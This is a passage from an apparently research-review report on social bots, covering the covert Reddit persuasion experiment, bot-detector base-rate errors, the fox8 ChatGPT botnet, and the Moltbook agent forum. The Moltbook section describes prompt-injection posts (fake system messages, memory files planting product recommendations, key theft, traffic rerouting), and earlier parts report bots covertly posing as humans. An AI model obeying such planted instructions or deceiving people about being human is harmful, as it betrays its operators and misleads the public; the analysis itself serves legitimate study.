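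Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that Reddit had improved its automated detection, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that it had increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

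MacGregor took a milder view of the researchers than most of his fellow moderators did. The researchers had answered questions quickly and handed over their documents, and he believed they meant well. He blamed a system in which nobody had the power to stop them. He also thought they had considered whether a comment might traumatise an individual reader but had not thought enough about the effect on the community.

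### Effects on the forum's norms

The experiment was not designed to detect effects on the community. The researchers recorded whether the author of a post awarded a delta, but not whether other members grew ruder or more polite, told more personal stories, or stopped posting. Their bots also commented on posts in all three conditions. If the researchers had left a random quarter of the posts alone, they could have compared the human discussion in threads with and without a bot. They might then have learned whether the bots' deltas added to the total or replaced deltas that authors would have given to people.

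The accounts were unlikely to change the forum's norms anyway, because they posted so little. They made about 15 comments a day on a forum that, by MacGregor's estimate, receives tens of thousands, so fewer than one comment in a thousand came from them. The archive contains barely more comments than threads, so two of the bots can seldom have appeared in the same discussion, and they cannot have fabricated a consensus there. They also didn't stay to form friendships, as the personas in Schroeder and colleagues' account of AI swarms are supposed to do. The experiment is evidence that a single comment by a stranger can win a concession, but it doesn't test any effect of scale.

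The disclosure may have affected the forum more than the comments did. The announcement drew about 1,500 replies, and MacGregor described the mood as collective outrage. He removed a death threat against the researchers. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. These reactions came from people who cared enough to comment, so they do not show how other members felt or how long the distrust lasted. Most operators of covert bots never announce themselves, so a forum full of undisclosed bots might keep its members' trust for years, then lose it suddenly if someone exposed the bots.

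Researchers could still look for a lasting change, because the forum's posts are public. They could compare how often members awarded deltas, drew on personal experience or questioned whether someone was human before and after 26 April 2025. A fall in deltas might mean that members had become more guarded, or it might reflect the end of the American election season, which had brought the forum a lot of traffic during the experiment. The counts would also include comments by any other covert bots active at the time, unless the researchers could reliably find them.

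## Observing Twitter and Facebook: finding the bots and measuring their effects

Researchers who observe a live platform can study people among their real friends and rivals, for months if necessary. But they don't know which accounts are bots, so they have to identify them first. If they mistake people who post a lot for bots, their findings may describe those people instead. Most of this research concerns Twitter before it became X, when researchers had free access to much of its data.

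### Scoring accounts and comparing them

The best-known detector, Indiana University's Botometer, scores accounts one at a time. Its developers collected accounts already labelled as bots or humans and trained a program to tell them apart. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, explain that the program uses more than 1,000 features, such as when the account was created, how often it tweets and how many followers its contacts have. The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees to give each account a score from 0 to 5. Some studies convert this to a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers then choose a cut-off and count every account above it as a bot.

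The accuracy of the scores depends on the labels in the training data, and some of those labels are doubtful. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the largest group of "bots" in the data consists of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected them never claimed that the accounts were automated.

Another approach is to look for accounts that behave too much alike. Researchers record the links each account shares, the posts it retweets, its wording or the times at which it posts. They score every pair of accounts for similarity, keep the most similar pairs and look for clusters. Two accounts that share one popular link are probably unrelated, but sharing forty obscure links within seconds of each other is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes DeBot, a tool that treats closely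 correlated activity as a sign of automation.

Comparing accounts can expose bots that look convincing individually, but it is less useful against bots that avoid each other, as the ones on r/changemyview mostly did. It also requires a cut-off for how similar accounts must be to count as coordinated. In the British election data that Di Marco and colleagues used, two accounts counted if their similarity score was in the top 1%. A rule like that will always flag some accounts, even if nobody is coordinating.

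### Why the number of bots matters to a detector

Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots, and a detector catches 90% of bots but wrongly flags 10% of humans. It flags 90 of the 100 bots and 90 of the 900 humans, so half of the flagged accounts are false positives (humans labeled as bots). A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 18% of the forum's accounts were bots, when the true figure is 10%.

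The same detector gives very different results if the number of bots changes.

| Bots among 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The share of bots in the whole population is called the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *t* is the share of bots that the detector catches and *f* is the share of humans it wrongly flags, then

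share of flagged accounts that are bots = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Researchers need to know *b* to decide how far to trust the flags, but *b* is often what they are trying to find out. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular. Choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, so researchers who expect many bots can choose a low cut-off and find many. Cut-offs vary a good deal between studies. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) mentions one study that used 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1 and another that used 0.76.

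Researchers can avoid this circularity if they know *t* and *f* for the population they are studying. In the example, they could subtract *f* (10%) from the 18% flagged and divide by 0.8, the difference between *t* and *f*, which gives the correct answer of 10%. But to learn *t* and *f*, they would have to check a random sample of accounts by hand, including some that the detector did not flag.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested how much the base rate matters in practice. Every day for three months in 2019, they collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts. Slightly more than half came from a collection that Botometer's developers had labelled and used to help train it. The rest were American and German politicians and openly labelled bots, chosen because a person could easily tell which were which. A randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human about 85% of the time. They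 also calculated roughly what share of flagged accounts were really bots, averaged over the possible cut-offs. With the same detector, this figure fell from 0.77 in the original data, where 40% of the accounts were bots, to 0.50 when they resampled the data to contain 15% bots.

### The dispute over false positives

Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, it scored 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter above 2.5 out of 5, the usual cut-off for labelling an account a bot. By May 2019, the figure had dropped to 0.4%. They suspect that Botometer's developers had added the politicians to its training data, in which case Congress was no longer a fair test. That month, Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and it classified 61% of the bots in one public collection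 as human.

Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that published studies had counted as bots. A study of tweets about vaccines had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts, and its authors shared the list. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account on it and managed to inspect 121. They found no sign of automation in 116 of these, which included the accounts of a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five, including one that advertised research jobs in the Netherlands, used some automation but had no connection with vaccine misinformation.

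If that sample is representative, the study counted about 190,000 humans as bots, or only 3.7% of the accounts it had scored. Because real bots were so rare, Botometer could have been right about 96% of the humans and still wrong about nearly every account it flagged.

Another study had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the method in May 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged followers and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a bot score near the maximum.

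Gallwitz and Kreil's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that research based on Botometer has studied only false positives and side effects of the method. Eleven of the 132 accounts they selected from the vaccine study had disappeared before they could look at them, and platforms do delete bots. If all eleven were bots, the share of automated accounts in the sample would rise from 4% to 12%. A person checking by hand could also miss a bot that wrote convincingly, although few bots could at the time. Gallwitz and Kreil had not seen a credible example of a malicious bot that passed for a person, but such examples have appeared since.

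*Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022), which uses Botometer, cites a higher accuracy score for it: 0.96, compared with the 0.85 that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found on the same measure. The paper also compares Botometer with another detector, Bot Sentinel. Botometer labelled 25.29% of the accounts as bots and Bot Sentinel labelled 26.53%, and the paper takes the similar totals as a sign that Botometer's estimate was accurate.

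But the two detectors agreed on only 61.93% of individual accounts. If both totals refer to the same accounts, two programs that flagged those shares at random would agree about 62% of the time, mostly because both would label the majority as human. Some disagreement is understandable because Bot Sentinel flags trolls and other badly behaved accounts as well as bots. Even so, the matching totals are not evidence that either program found the right accounts.

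### Language models and the fox8 botnet

Older detectors had another weakness once language models became widely available. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. Yang and Menczer named the network fox8 after one of the websites it promoted.

The operator carelessly let the bots post some of ChatGPT's refusals unedited, and these often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, all registered on 8 or 9 February 2023. Yang and Menczer then counted an account as part of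 the network if it had linked to one of those sites. Their search would have missed any fox8 bot that had never posted the phrase.

The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many occasionally posted photographs, often selfies, taken from other websites and social media. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites. The rest were ordinary-looking posts, replies and retweets, so the bots' purpose was hard to see from any one tweet, as with the invented cookware bot. Most of the accounts were over seven years old. Each bot followed about 13 others on average, and replies between two bots were about twelve times as likely as replies between two accounts in a comparison group.

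The refusals also show some of what the operator asked for. Of 1,205 tweets that exposed an account as a bot, 81% came from requests for harmful or abusive content. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this percentage can't be applied to the network's tweets as a whole.

Botometer identified almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts had plausible profiles and varied activity. Yang and Menczer then tried two detectors of machine-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets in which the bot called itself an AI language model. A detector from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was more promising. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the cut-off that best separated the fox8 bots from 1,140 human accounts.

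That result did not hold up on ordinary Twitter accounts. When Yang and Menczer applied the same cut-off to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60, against a cut-off of 52.7. As in the forum example, a detector tuned on equal numbers of bots and humans did badly where bots were rare.

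Fox8 is now mainly of historical interest, as good evidence that bots using a language model were active on Twitter by early 2023. A more careful operator could filter out refusals or use a model that does not refuse. The links between the accounts would be harder to hide, because the bots had to promote the same sites to be useful. Comparing accounts may therefore still help detect bots when their writing no longer does.

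### Bots and fading ties after the Black Lives Matter protests

Few observational studies examine how bots affect relations between people. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied this in the American protests that followed George Floyd's death on 25 May 2020. They collected about 2.5 million tweets about Black Lives Matter, the movement against racism and police violence, from the peak of the protests on 7 and 8 June. They connected two users if one had retweeted or quoted the other, then repeatedly removed anyone with fewer than two connections, which left a core of 92,078 users.

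The researchers counted an account as a bot if Botometer scored it above 0.65 out of 1 and at least one other program, which they had trained, also classified it as a bot. By this standard, 55% of the core users were bots, 30% were human, and the rest were unclassified. The share of bots fell to 42% when the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.75. Only about 12% of interactions at the peak were between two humans.

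The researchers then looked at whom the same users retweeted on 1 and 2 September, nearly three months later, and used two measures of how closely the humans were still connected. One is the clustering coefficient, which is calculated for each person. For someone with *k* human contacts who have *e* connections among themselves, it is

*C* = 2*e* / *k*(*k* − 1)

If four contacts have three of the six possible connections among themselves, the coefficient is 0.5. If two of those three connections disappear, it falls to about 0.17. The person's exposure to bots is the number of connections between their contacts and bots. Li and colleagues left out the person's own connections to bots because people choose those for themselves. This part of the study covered 3,291 people who were active before, during and after the peak.

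The other measure applies to small communities. The researchers looked for sets of four accounts that were all connected to each other, and merged sets that shared three members. They kept the 642 resulting communities with at least three humans. For each one, they calculated what share of the possible connections between humans existed in June and in September. Bot exposure was the share of possible human–bot connections that existed in June. For example, a community of five humans and four bots has 20 possible human–bot connections, so five actual ones would give an exposure of 0.25.

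On both measures, greater exposure to bots in June was associated with a worse change in human connections by September. Li and colleagues conclude that bots may weaken a movement by dissolving the ties between its members, even without changing anyone's opinions. If so, counting how many people believe a bot's posts would miss much of the damage.

### How strong the evidence on cohesion is

The relationship is weak. Bot exposure alone explains 2.6% of the variation in how people's clustering changed and 4.8% of the variation among communities. For individuals, the relationship also depends heavily on what else the calculation includes. The table shows the estimates at the 0.65 cut-off, with each row adding something to the calculation in the row above.

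| What the calculation includes | Estimate for bot exposure | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Bot exposure only | −0.282 | 2.6% |
| Clustering before the protests | −0.028 (not significant) | 68.4% |
| Account age, activity and similar details | −0.040 (significant) | 68.8% |
| Support for Black Lives Matter | −0.028 (not significant) | 68.8% |

The original estimate shrinks by nine tenths once the calculation includes how closely connected people's contacts were in May, before the protests. The remainder is statistically significant in one version but not in the versions before and after it. Clustering rose on average for people with no bot exposure, so a negative estimate may mean only that people with a little exposure gained less, not that they lost connections.

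The number of contacts is another possible problem, because someone with fifty contacts will usually have more connections between those contacts and bots than someone with five. In their methods section, Li and colleagues list the number of contacts before the protests among their controls, but the published estimates include no such term. This problem is less likely to affect the community estimates because they use shares instead of counts. They also remained significant at every cut-off, though they shrank by about two fifths at the stricter ones.

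Li and colleagues report that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. They had a language model rate each person's earlier tweets from −1 (strong opposition) to +1 (strong support) and counted those above 0.6 as supporters, so the comparison group included people who were mildly in favour. Greater exposure was associated with a small decline in clustering among supporters (−0.06) and a larger increase in the comparison group (+0.15). The increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots weaken human ties in general. The difference between the groups was not significant for communities, and it disappeared for individuals when the researchers counted only tweets about Black Lives Matter in the later period.

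Retweets are also a weak measure of social ties, because people retweet politicians and celebrities they have never met, and friends who talk every day may never retweet one another. Each snapshot covers only two days, so a tie counts as lost if neither person retweeted the other on 1 or 2 September. Li and colleagues measured the June ties from tweets about the protests and the September ties from tweets on any subject, because they wanted to know whether people stayed connected after the topic faded. When they used only protest tweets for both periods, the main estimates stayed negative, but only 714 of the 3,291 people remained in the calculation.

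The groups most exposed to bots could have lost more connections even if the bots had no effect. Bots probably concentrate where a protest is most active, and those places also attract people who join briefly and then lose interest. Activists might have moved their conversations to private groups, or Twitter might have suspended some of their contacts. Li and colleagues also write that the loss of connections had little to do with what the bots said, but they did not test this, because none of their estimates includes the content of the bots' tweets.

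The bot labels may be the greatest difficulty. This study labelled more than half of a protest's core users as bots, whereas the vaccine study flagged 3.8% of accounts, even though its cut-off of 0.5 was looser. Different versions of Botometer and the focus on a highly connected core could account for part of the gap. But people who retweet constantly during a protest are easy to mistake for bots, and the paper describes no hand check of the flagged accounts. Li and colleagues raised the cut-off to guard against false positives, but that would not help much if devoted activists were among the highest scorers. In September, 12% of the "bots" were retweeting about Black Lives Matter, compared with 5% of the humans. Those accounts could be persistent software, but committed campaigners would also keep retweeting.

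If many of the bots were really campaigners, the study would show that people surrounded by very active campaigners in June had contacts who were less closely connected in September, which would be a finding about how protests wind down. A platform's sudden purge of bots would be a better test, especially if the platform published a list of the accounts it removed. Researchers could then compare communities that lost many bots with similar communities that lost few, and see whether human connections recovered in the first group.

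### How far bots and coordinated accounts reach

Other studies have found bots in less influential positions. One example is González-Bailón and De Domenico's 2021 paper, *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*. Verified accounts at that time mostly belonged to public figures and organisations. The finding need not contradict Li and colleagues, since a bot that reaches few people could still disrupt their conversations. But it makes bots unlikely to be the main cause of a platform-wide change.

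Bots can also be very active without reaching many people who disagree with them. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports that a small number of bots wrote a disproportionate share of tweets about the impeachment. Those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per bot than the others, probably because so many of their followers already shared their politics. The bots generally spread lower-quality news than people did, but their language was less toxic. If a community's tone worsened during the impeachment, its human members might therefore have been the cause.

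Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured exposure more directly in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and collected the tweets that appeared in those users' feeds. The finding mentioned earlier, that 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian content, comes from this study. The Internet Research Agency employed people to run its accounts, so the results concern coordinated accounts with a hidden goal, not necessarily bots.

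In the last month of the election campaign, an average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. A few heavy users pulled up the average, and the typical respondent saw no posts from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats and independents did, so the posts mainly reached people who already supported the candidate they were meant to help. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, usually by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. A community's own members can therefore do most of the spreading without knowing that the posts are part of an influence campaign.

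Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect on the electorate, but much weaker evidence about heavy exposure, since the most exposed 1% of the sample is only about 15 people. They recorded which posts appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person read. They also did not study whether people became ruder, stopped posting or lost touch with one another, so exposure could still harm a forum in ways their surveys would miss.

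Di Marco and colleagues measured how well coordinated accounts were placed to spread a post. They took the tree formed by a post and its retweets, and counted the other users who had received the post directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the most users that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the tree, and scored the actual count as a percentage of that maximum. In one of their examples, three accounts in a tree of ten can reach at most six others. If the real accounts had reached three, they would score 50%.

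A large tree has too many possible arrangements for a computer to try them all, so Di Marco and colleagues' method starts with the smallest branches. For each branch, it finds the best result for every possible number of coordinated accounts, once with the account at the base coordinated and once without. It then combines these results to solve larger branches until it reaches the original post. This made it practical to analyse 4,116 trees from the 2019 British general election.

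In the larger trees, the coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10% of the possible influence, but ordinary users might have done no better. Every account in a tree except the first receives the post from one other account, so an average account passes it to slightly fewer than one. Twenty accounts chosen at random from a tree of 1,000 would therefore reach about twenty others. If accounts in the best twenty positions would reach 400, the random accounts would achieve 5% of the possible influence. The election analysis does not compare the coordinated accounts with ordinary ones, so it cannot show whether coordination gave them an advantage. It is also uncertain whether the accounts were deceptive, because researchers labelled them based only on their similar behaviour.

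Di Marco and colleagues also studied accounts that Twitter had removed and identified as part of state-backed campaigns. They simulated how far a post would spread through the retweet network if all of a campaign's accounts shared it and each connection had a 30% chance of passing it on. They compared this with the spread from the same number of accounts chosen at random or from the most densely connected part of the network. Most of the Iranian campaigns and the one in Ecuador spread the post further than the well-connected accounts did, while the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse. The number of accounts in a campaign did not explain these differences, so the accounts' positions in the network probably mattered more.

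These campaigns were well placed to spread posts, but the simulation does not show that their posts actually spread. It leaves out Twitter's ranking of posts and assumes that every user is equally willing to share. The networks also include only the campaign accounts and users connected with the same topics, so an account could be central there and still be unknown to almost everyone else on Twitter.

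### Facebook

Much less is known about Facebook, partly because outsiders can see little of what appears in people's feeds. After the 2016 election, Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen content from the Russian campaign over two years. Twitter said that people had viewed such content 288 million times in two and a half months. Eady and colleagues point out that these figures are not comparable, because one counts people and the other counts views. They estimate that at least 32 million American Twitter users were potentially exposed in the eight months before the election. Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users, so the campaign may have reached a similar proportion of people on each platform.

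A total like 126 million can mislead because it counts someone who might have scrolled past one post the same as someone who saw hundreds. The Twitter total is in the tens of millions, but survey data showed that exposure there was extremely concentrated. Researchers would need to know what appeared in individual users' feeds to find out whether the same was true of Facebook.

Researchers can still look for coordinated link sharing among public pages and groups, using the same reasoning as on Twitter. If a cooking page, a football page and a prayer group repeatedly post the same obscure link within seconds of one another, one operator may be running all three. Researchers have to interpret this evidence carefully, because a newspaper company's local pages might openly do the same thing. Knowing who manages the pages would settle the matter, but often only Facebook has that information.

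Researchers can't use link sharing to study a page that attracts followers with AI-generated images and never posts links. They can count the page's reactions and comments, but those counts don't show how many people mistook the images for photographs or how many comments came from other bots. Nor do they show whether people chose to follow the page or Facebook's ranking put it in front of them. If the page later starts selling something, its earlier popularity would show how it gathered an audience, but not how many of those people bought anything.

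Studying X has become harder too. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that the end of free access to its data might make it impossible to repeat their work or find new networks in the same way. Li and colleagues can share the IDs of the tweets they used, but X's rules forbid publishing the tweets or user profiles. Checking by hand whether those 50,982 "bots" were people would require getting the data from X again, and any accounts that have since disappeared would be missing.

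## Platforms populated by bots: Moltbook and Chirper

Some newer platforms are meant only for bots, which should let researchers watch thousands of agents influence one another in public. On Moltbook, the most discussed of these platforms, identifying posts that came from people proved as hard as identifying bot accounts had been on Twitter.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with communities called submolts, but in theory only agents may write there. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. The operator writes plain-text files that set the agent's personality and posting rules. The agent checks Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more, reads some posts, decides whether to write anything, and stops until the next check.

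Within days the forum had posts about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Screenshots spread widely, and some commentators took them as evidence that the agents were organising themselves.

The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that a misconfigured database let outsiders read and change everything on the platform, including private messages and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. The database showed that only about 17,000 people were behind those agents, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told CTech that anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

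The average of 88 agents per person is probably higher than the number of active agents each person ran. Li found posts or comments by only 55,932 agents in the first fortnight, less than 4% of the 1.5 million Moltbook claimed, so most may never have written anything. Li also identified 18,651 X accounts belonging to operators. If those accounts cover all the active agents, each operator had about three on average.

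Moltbook went offline because of the breach and returned on 3 February. It then introduced a test to keep people out, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person or a language model can get past it. Li wrote, prematurely, that the platform had largely wound down by 6 February. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used data from 5 March containing 673,127 posts, about three times as many as Li had found by 10 February. If both collections were complete, agents added about 19,000 posts a day between those dates, less than half the peak of nearly 43,000 on 31 January.

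### Telling agents from people by their timing

An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent whenever an idea strikes will produce uneven ones. Li used this difference to estimate how many agents people were steering. For each author with at least five posts, Li calculated

*c* = *s* / *m*

Here *m* is the average interval between an author's posts, and *s* is the standard deviation of those intervals. Li treats authors with a *c* below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. By this measure, 15.3% of 9,838 authors looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. The other 46,094 authors had posted too rarely to classify.

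These invented examples show how the measure works and where it goes wrong.

| Who is posting | Hours between posts | *c* | Li's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on a four-hour schedule | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | Autonomous |
| The same agent on a laptop that its operator closes every night | 4, 4, 4, 12, repeated | 0.58 | Unclear |
| The same agent during one site outage | 4, 4, 4, 44, 4, 4 | 1.40 | Human-influenced |
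| A person who prompts an agent at nine every morning | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 0 | Autonomous |

In the outage example, the six intervals average about 10.7 hours. The standard deviation is about 14.9 hours, or 1.4 times the average. The outage makes the agent look human-influenced, even though nobody interfered with it.

Moltbook's shutdown was an outage of this kind, and Li's method does not account for it. Li discards only intervals shorter than one second, so the gap stays in the record of every agent that posted both before and after the shutdown. A longer record would help little. An agent that posted every four hours for a fortnight, except during a 44-hour outage, would still score about 1.02.

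The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li calls it 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper's methods section are about 68 hours apart. If the shutdown began a day later, on 1 February, it would have lasted 44 hours. The later start would also explain why 10a Labs recorded posts on the evening of 31 January, when the site was supposedly offline.

The outage cannot explain all the irregular posting, because about two thirds of the authors Li found first posted after it ended. Li also repeated the calculation for separate three-day periods, which mostly avoids the problem. Only 9.2% of authors looked autonomous just before the restart, compared with 47.9% just after it and 39.3% in the last few days. Irregular posting was therefore common early on even without the gap. But the later figures are so far above the overall estimate of 15.3% that this estimate is a poor guide to how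 autonomous Moltbook was at any particular time. Shorter periods also tend to make authors look more regular, so the effect of the outage remains unclear.

Regular timing is weak evidence of autonomy. The typical "autonomous" author posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that checked in every four hours and wrote one post each time would post only six times a day. Some of these accounts may have been simple scripts on a timer.

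Li uses the restart after the shutdown to validate the method. Every agent needed a new access key, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular posting intervals, which Li takes as a sign that people brought their agents back first. However, any agent that had posted before the shutdown and returned immediately would have a long gap in its record, so it would look irregular even if it had otherwise kept perfectly to its schedule. Elsewhere Li claims the opposite, that scheduled agents resumed before people did. Li acknowledges finishing the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

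The same problem weakens Li's conclusion that people were behind Moltbook's most famous themes. Li identified the first author to post about each of six themes and found that none had clearly regular timing. But every theme whose first post Li dates began between 28 and 30 January, so its first author's record would contain the gap if that author kept posting after the restart. Li also treats a theme as human-driven if it became less than half as common after the restart, although themes can fade for other reasons. The phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions suggested to agents, declined more than talk of consciousness did.

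Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, offers better evidence for the conclusion. He traced several of the viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the platform.

Li's evidence of coordination is also stronger, because it does not depend on *c*. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li collected up to 5 February, and nearly all of those with a usable date were posted that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Yet their comments were more varied than a typical agent's, so a detector that compared only wording could have missed them. Over the whole fortnight, the four accounts wrote about 3.4% of the 3.86 million comments Moltbook counted.

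### Posts that redirect the agents that read them

Prompt injection, which redirected the hypothetical hiking bot, can also come from an ordinary forum post. A language model processes forum posts and its operator's instructions together as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A Moltbook post can keep affecting an agent after the post is gone. Suppose a small accounting firm runs an agent that reads Moltbook for tips. One post offers a file that will supposedly improve the agent's memory, and the agent saves it. The file also contains a line telling the agent to recommend a certain tax program whenever anyone asks about deductions. The agent now reads that line every time it starts. The firm could check everything it wrote for the agent and find nothing wrong, because the line is in the saved file.

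10a Labs, a security research company, found posts on Moltbook that seemed designed to manipulate the agents reading them. Some imitated system messages and told agents to upvote or follow an account. Others offered files that would change an agent's settings, asked for its access keys, or gave instructions that would run unknown programs on the operator's computer. Some encouraged agents to send their traffic through a stranger's server, where the stranger could read it and alter the replies. These posts appeared among ordinary discussions of tools and automation, so avoiding disreputable communities would not have protected an agent.

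10a Labs had a language model classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. It labelled 18.28% as harmful, but only 1.48% as malicious, the category that includes scams, theft of access keys and dangerous instructions. It labelled another 3.7% as toxic, meaning hostile or insulting.

Most of the harmful posts, 12.88% of all posts, were classed as manipulative, a category that covers emotional pressure, false authority and demands for obedience. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs cautions that it may be too broad. Without it, the harmful share would be a little over 5%. The figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed them by hand.

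A few accounts can also distort these percentages. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. Some of the posts used fake system messages to ask for upvotes and follows. If the model labelled all 7,179 as harmful, the two accounts produced about a sixth of the harmful posts in the study.

10a Labs measured how many of these posts agents might read, but did not test whether agents obeyed them. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classified the replies to posts that attacked or tried to manipulate other agents. About 4.9% of replies went along with the post, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 17% discussed it as a philosophical idea. These replies give only a rough idea of obedience, because an agent could agree in a comment and do nothing, or follow an instruction without commenting. A direct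 test would use a harmless instruction with a visible result. One Moltbook post included such a test, a hidden request for readers to reply with a code word.

### Repeated posts, short threads and a few loud accounts

Much of Moltbook's apparent activity came from repetition. Zhang and colleagues found one identical post 2,411 times under 136 names. The post was a request to create units of a cryptocurrency, so its author probably wanted a program to process it and cared little whether it convinced other agents. The study found that 13.7% of the agents shared a naming pattern, posted duplicates or were active at nearly the same times as others. Some of these agents could still have been independent, since two agents on the same schedule may well post at the same time.

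Votes were also an unreliable sign of agreement. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 points, although Zhang and colleagues found only 27,269 agents on the platform in that period. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included a program to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones on average, and conclude that the platform rewarded attacks. But the four highest-scoring posts seem to account for more than half of the points that attack posts received. Three of those four came from accounts in the group that Li found commenting 12 seconds apart, so the scores may show only that someone had learned how to inflate them.

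In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much coordination helped a post. They counted engagement as coordinated if at least five agents commented or voted on a post within ten minutes, then compared these posts with others from the same submolt and a similar time. The coordinated posts received about six times as many comments and votes in their first five days, or four to five times as many when the researchers left out accounts linked to the platform.

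This comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose the coordinated posts for their burst of attention and then counted that attention in the result. Zhang and colleagues report that 90.3% of posts on the site received their first reply within a minute, so five agents in ten minutes might also be normal for a popular post. Mukherjee and colleagues report an association and do not claim that coordination caused the extra engagement.

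Agents seldom had conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post and fewer than one in a thousand were two or more levels further down. Of the pairs in which one agent replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. Li put the figure at about 1%, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, also found about 1%, though they collected only direct comments on posts. Half of the accounts in their data had less than two and a half minutes between their first and last recorded actions.

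A discussion norm could hardly develop on Moltbook, because most agents did not stay long enough, or return to the same partners often enough, to learn from one another's reactions. Zhang and colleagues found that average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 in 48 hours, but thousands of new agents were arriving at the time, and they alone could have lowered the average.

Political persuasion was rare and came from very few accounts. Jose and colleagues used a language model to find posts that were both political and propaganda, which they define as deliberate attempts to shape attitudes with rhetorical techniques. About 1% of posts were both. Only 1,402 of roughly 93,700 agents wrote any such posts, and 50 agents wrote 49% of them. According to the paper's abstract, "4% of agents" wrote 51%, but that is 4% of the 1,402, or about six in every 10,000 agents on the platform.

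Five Moltbook communities contained 70% of the propaganda, mostly because one of them, the general submolt, was so large. It had 56% of the propaganda but 62% of all posts, so propaganda was slightly less common there than elsewhere. In some small political communities, propaganda made up more than three quarters of posts.

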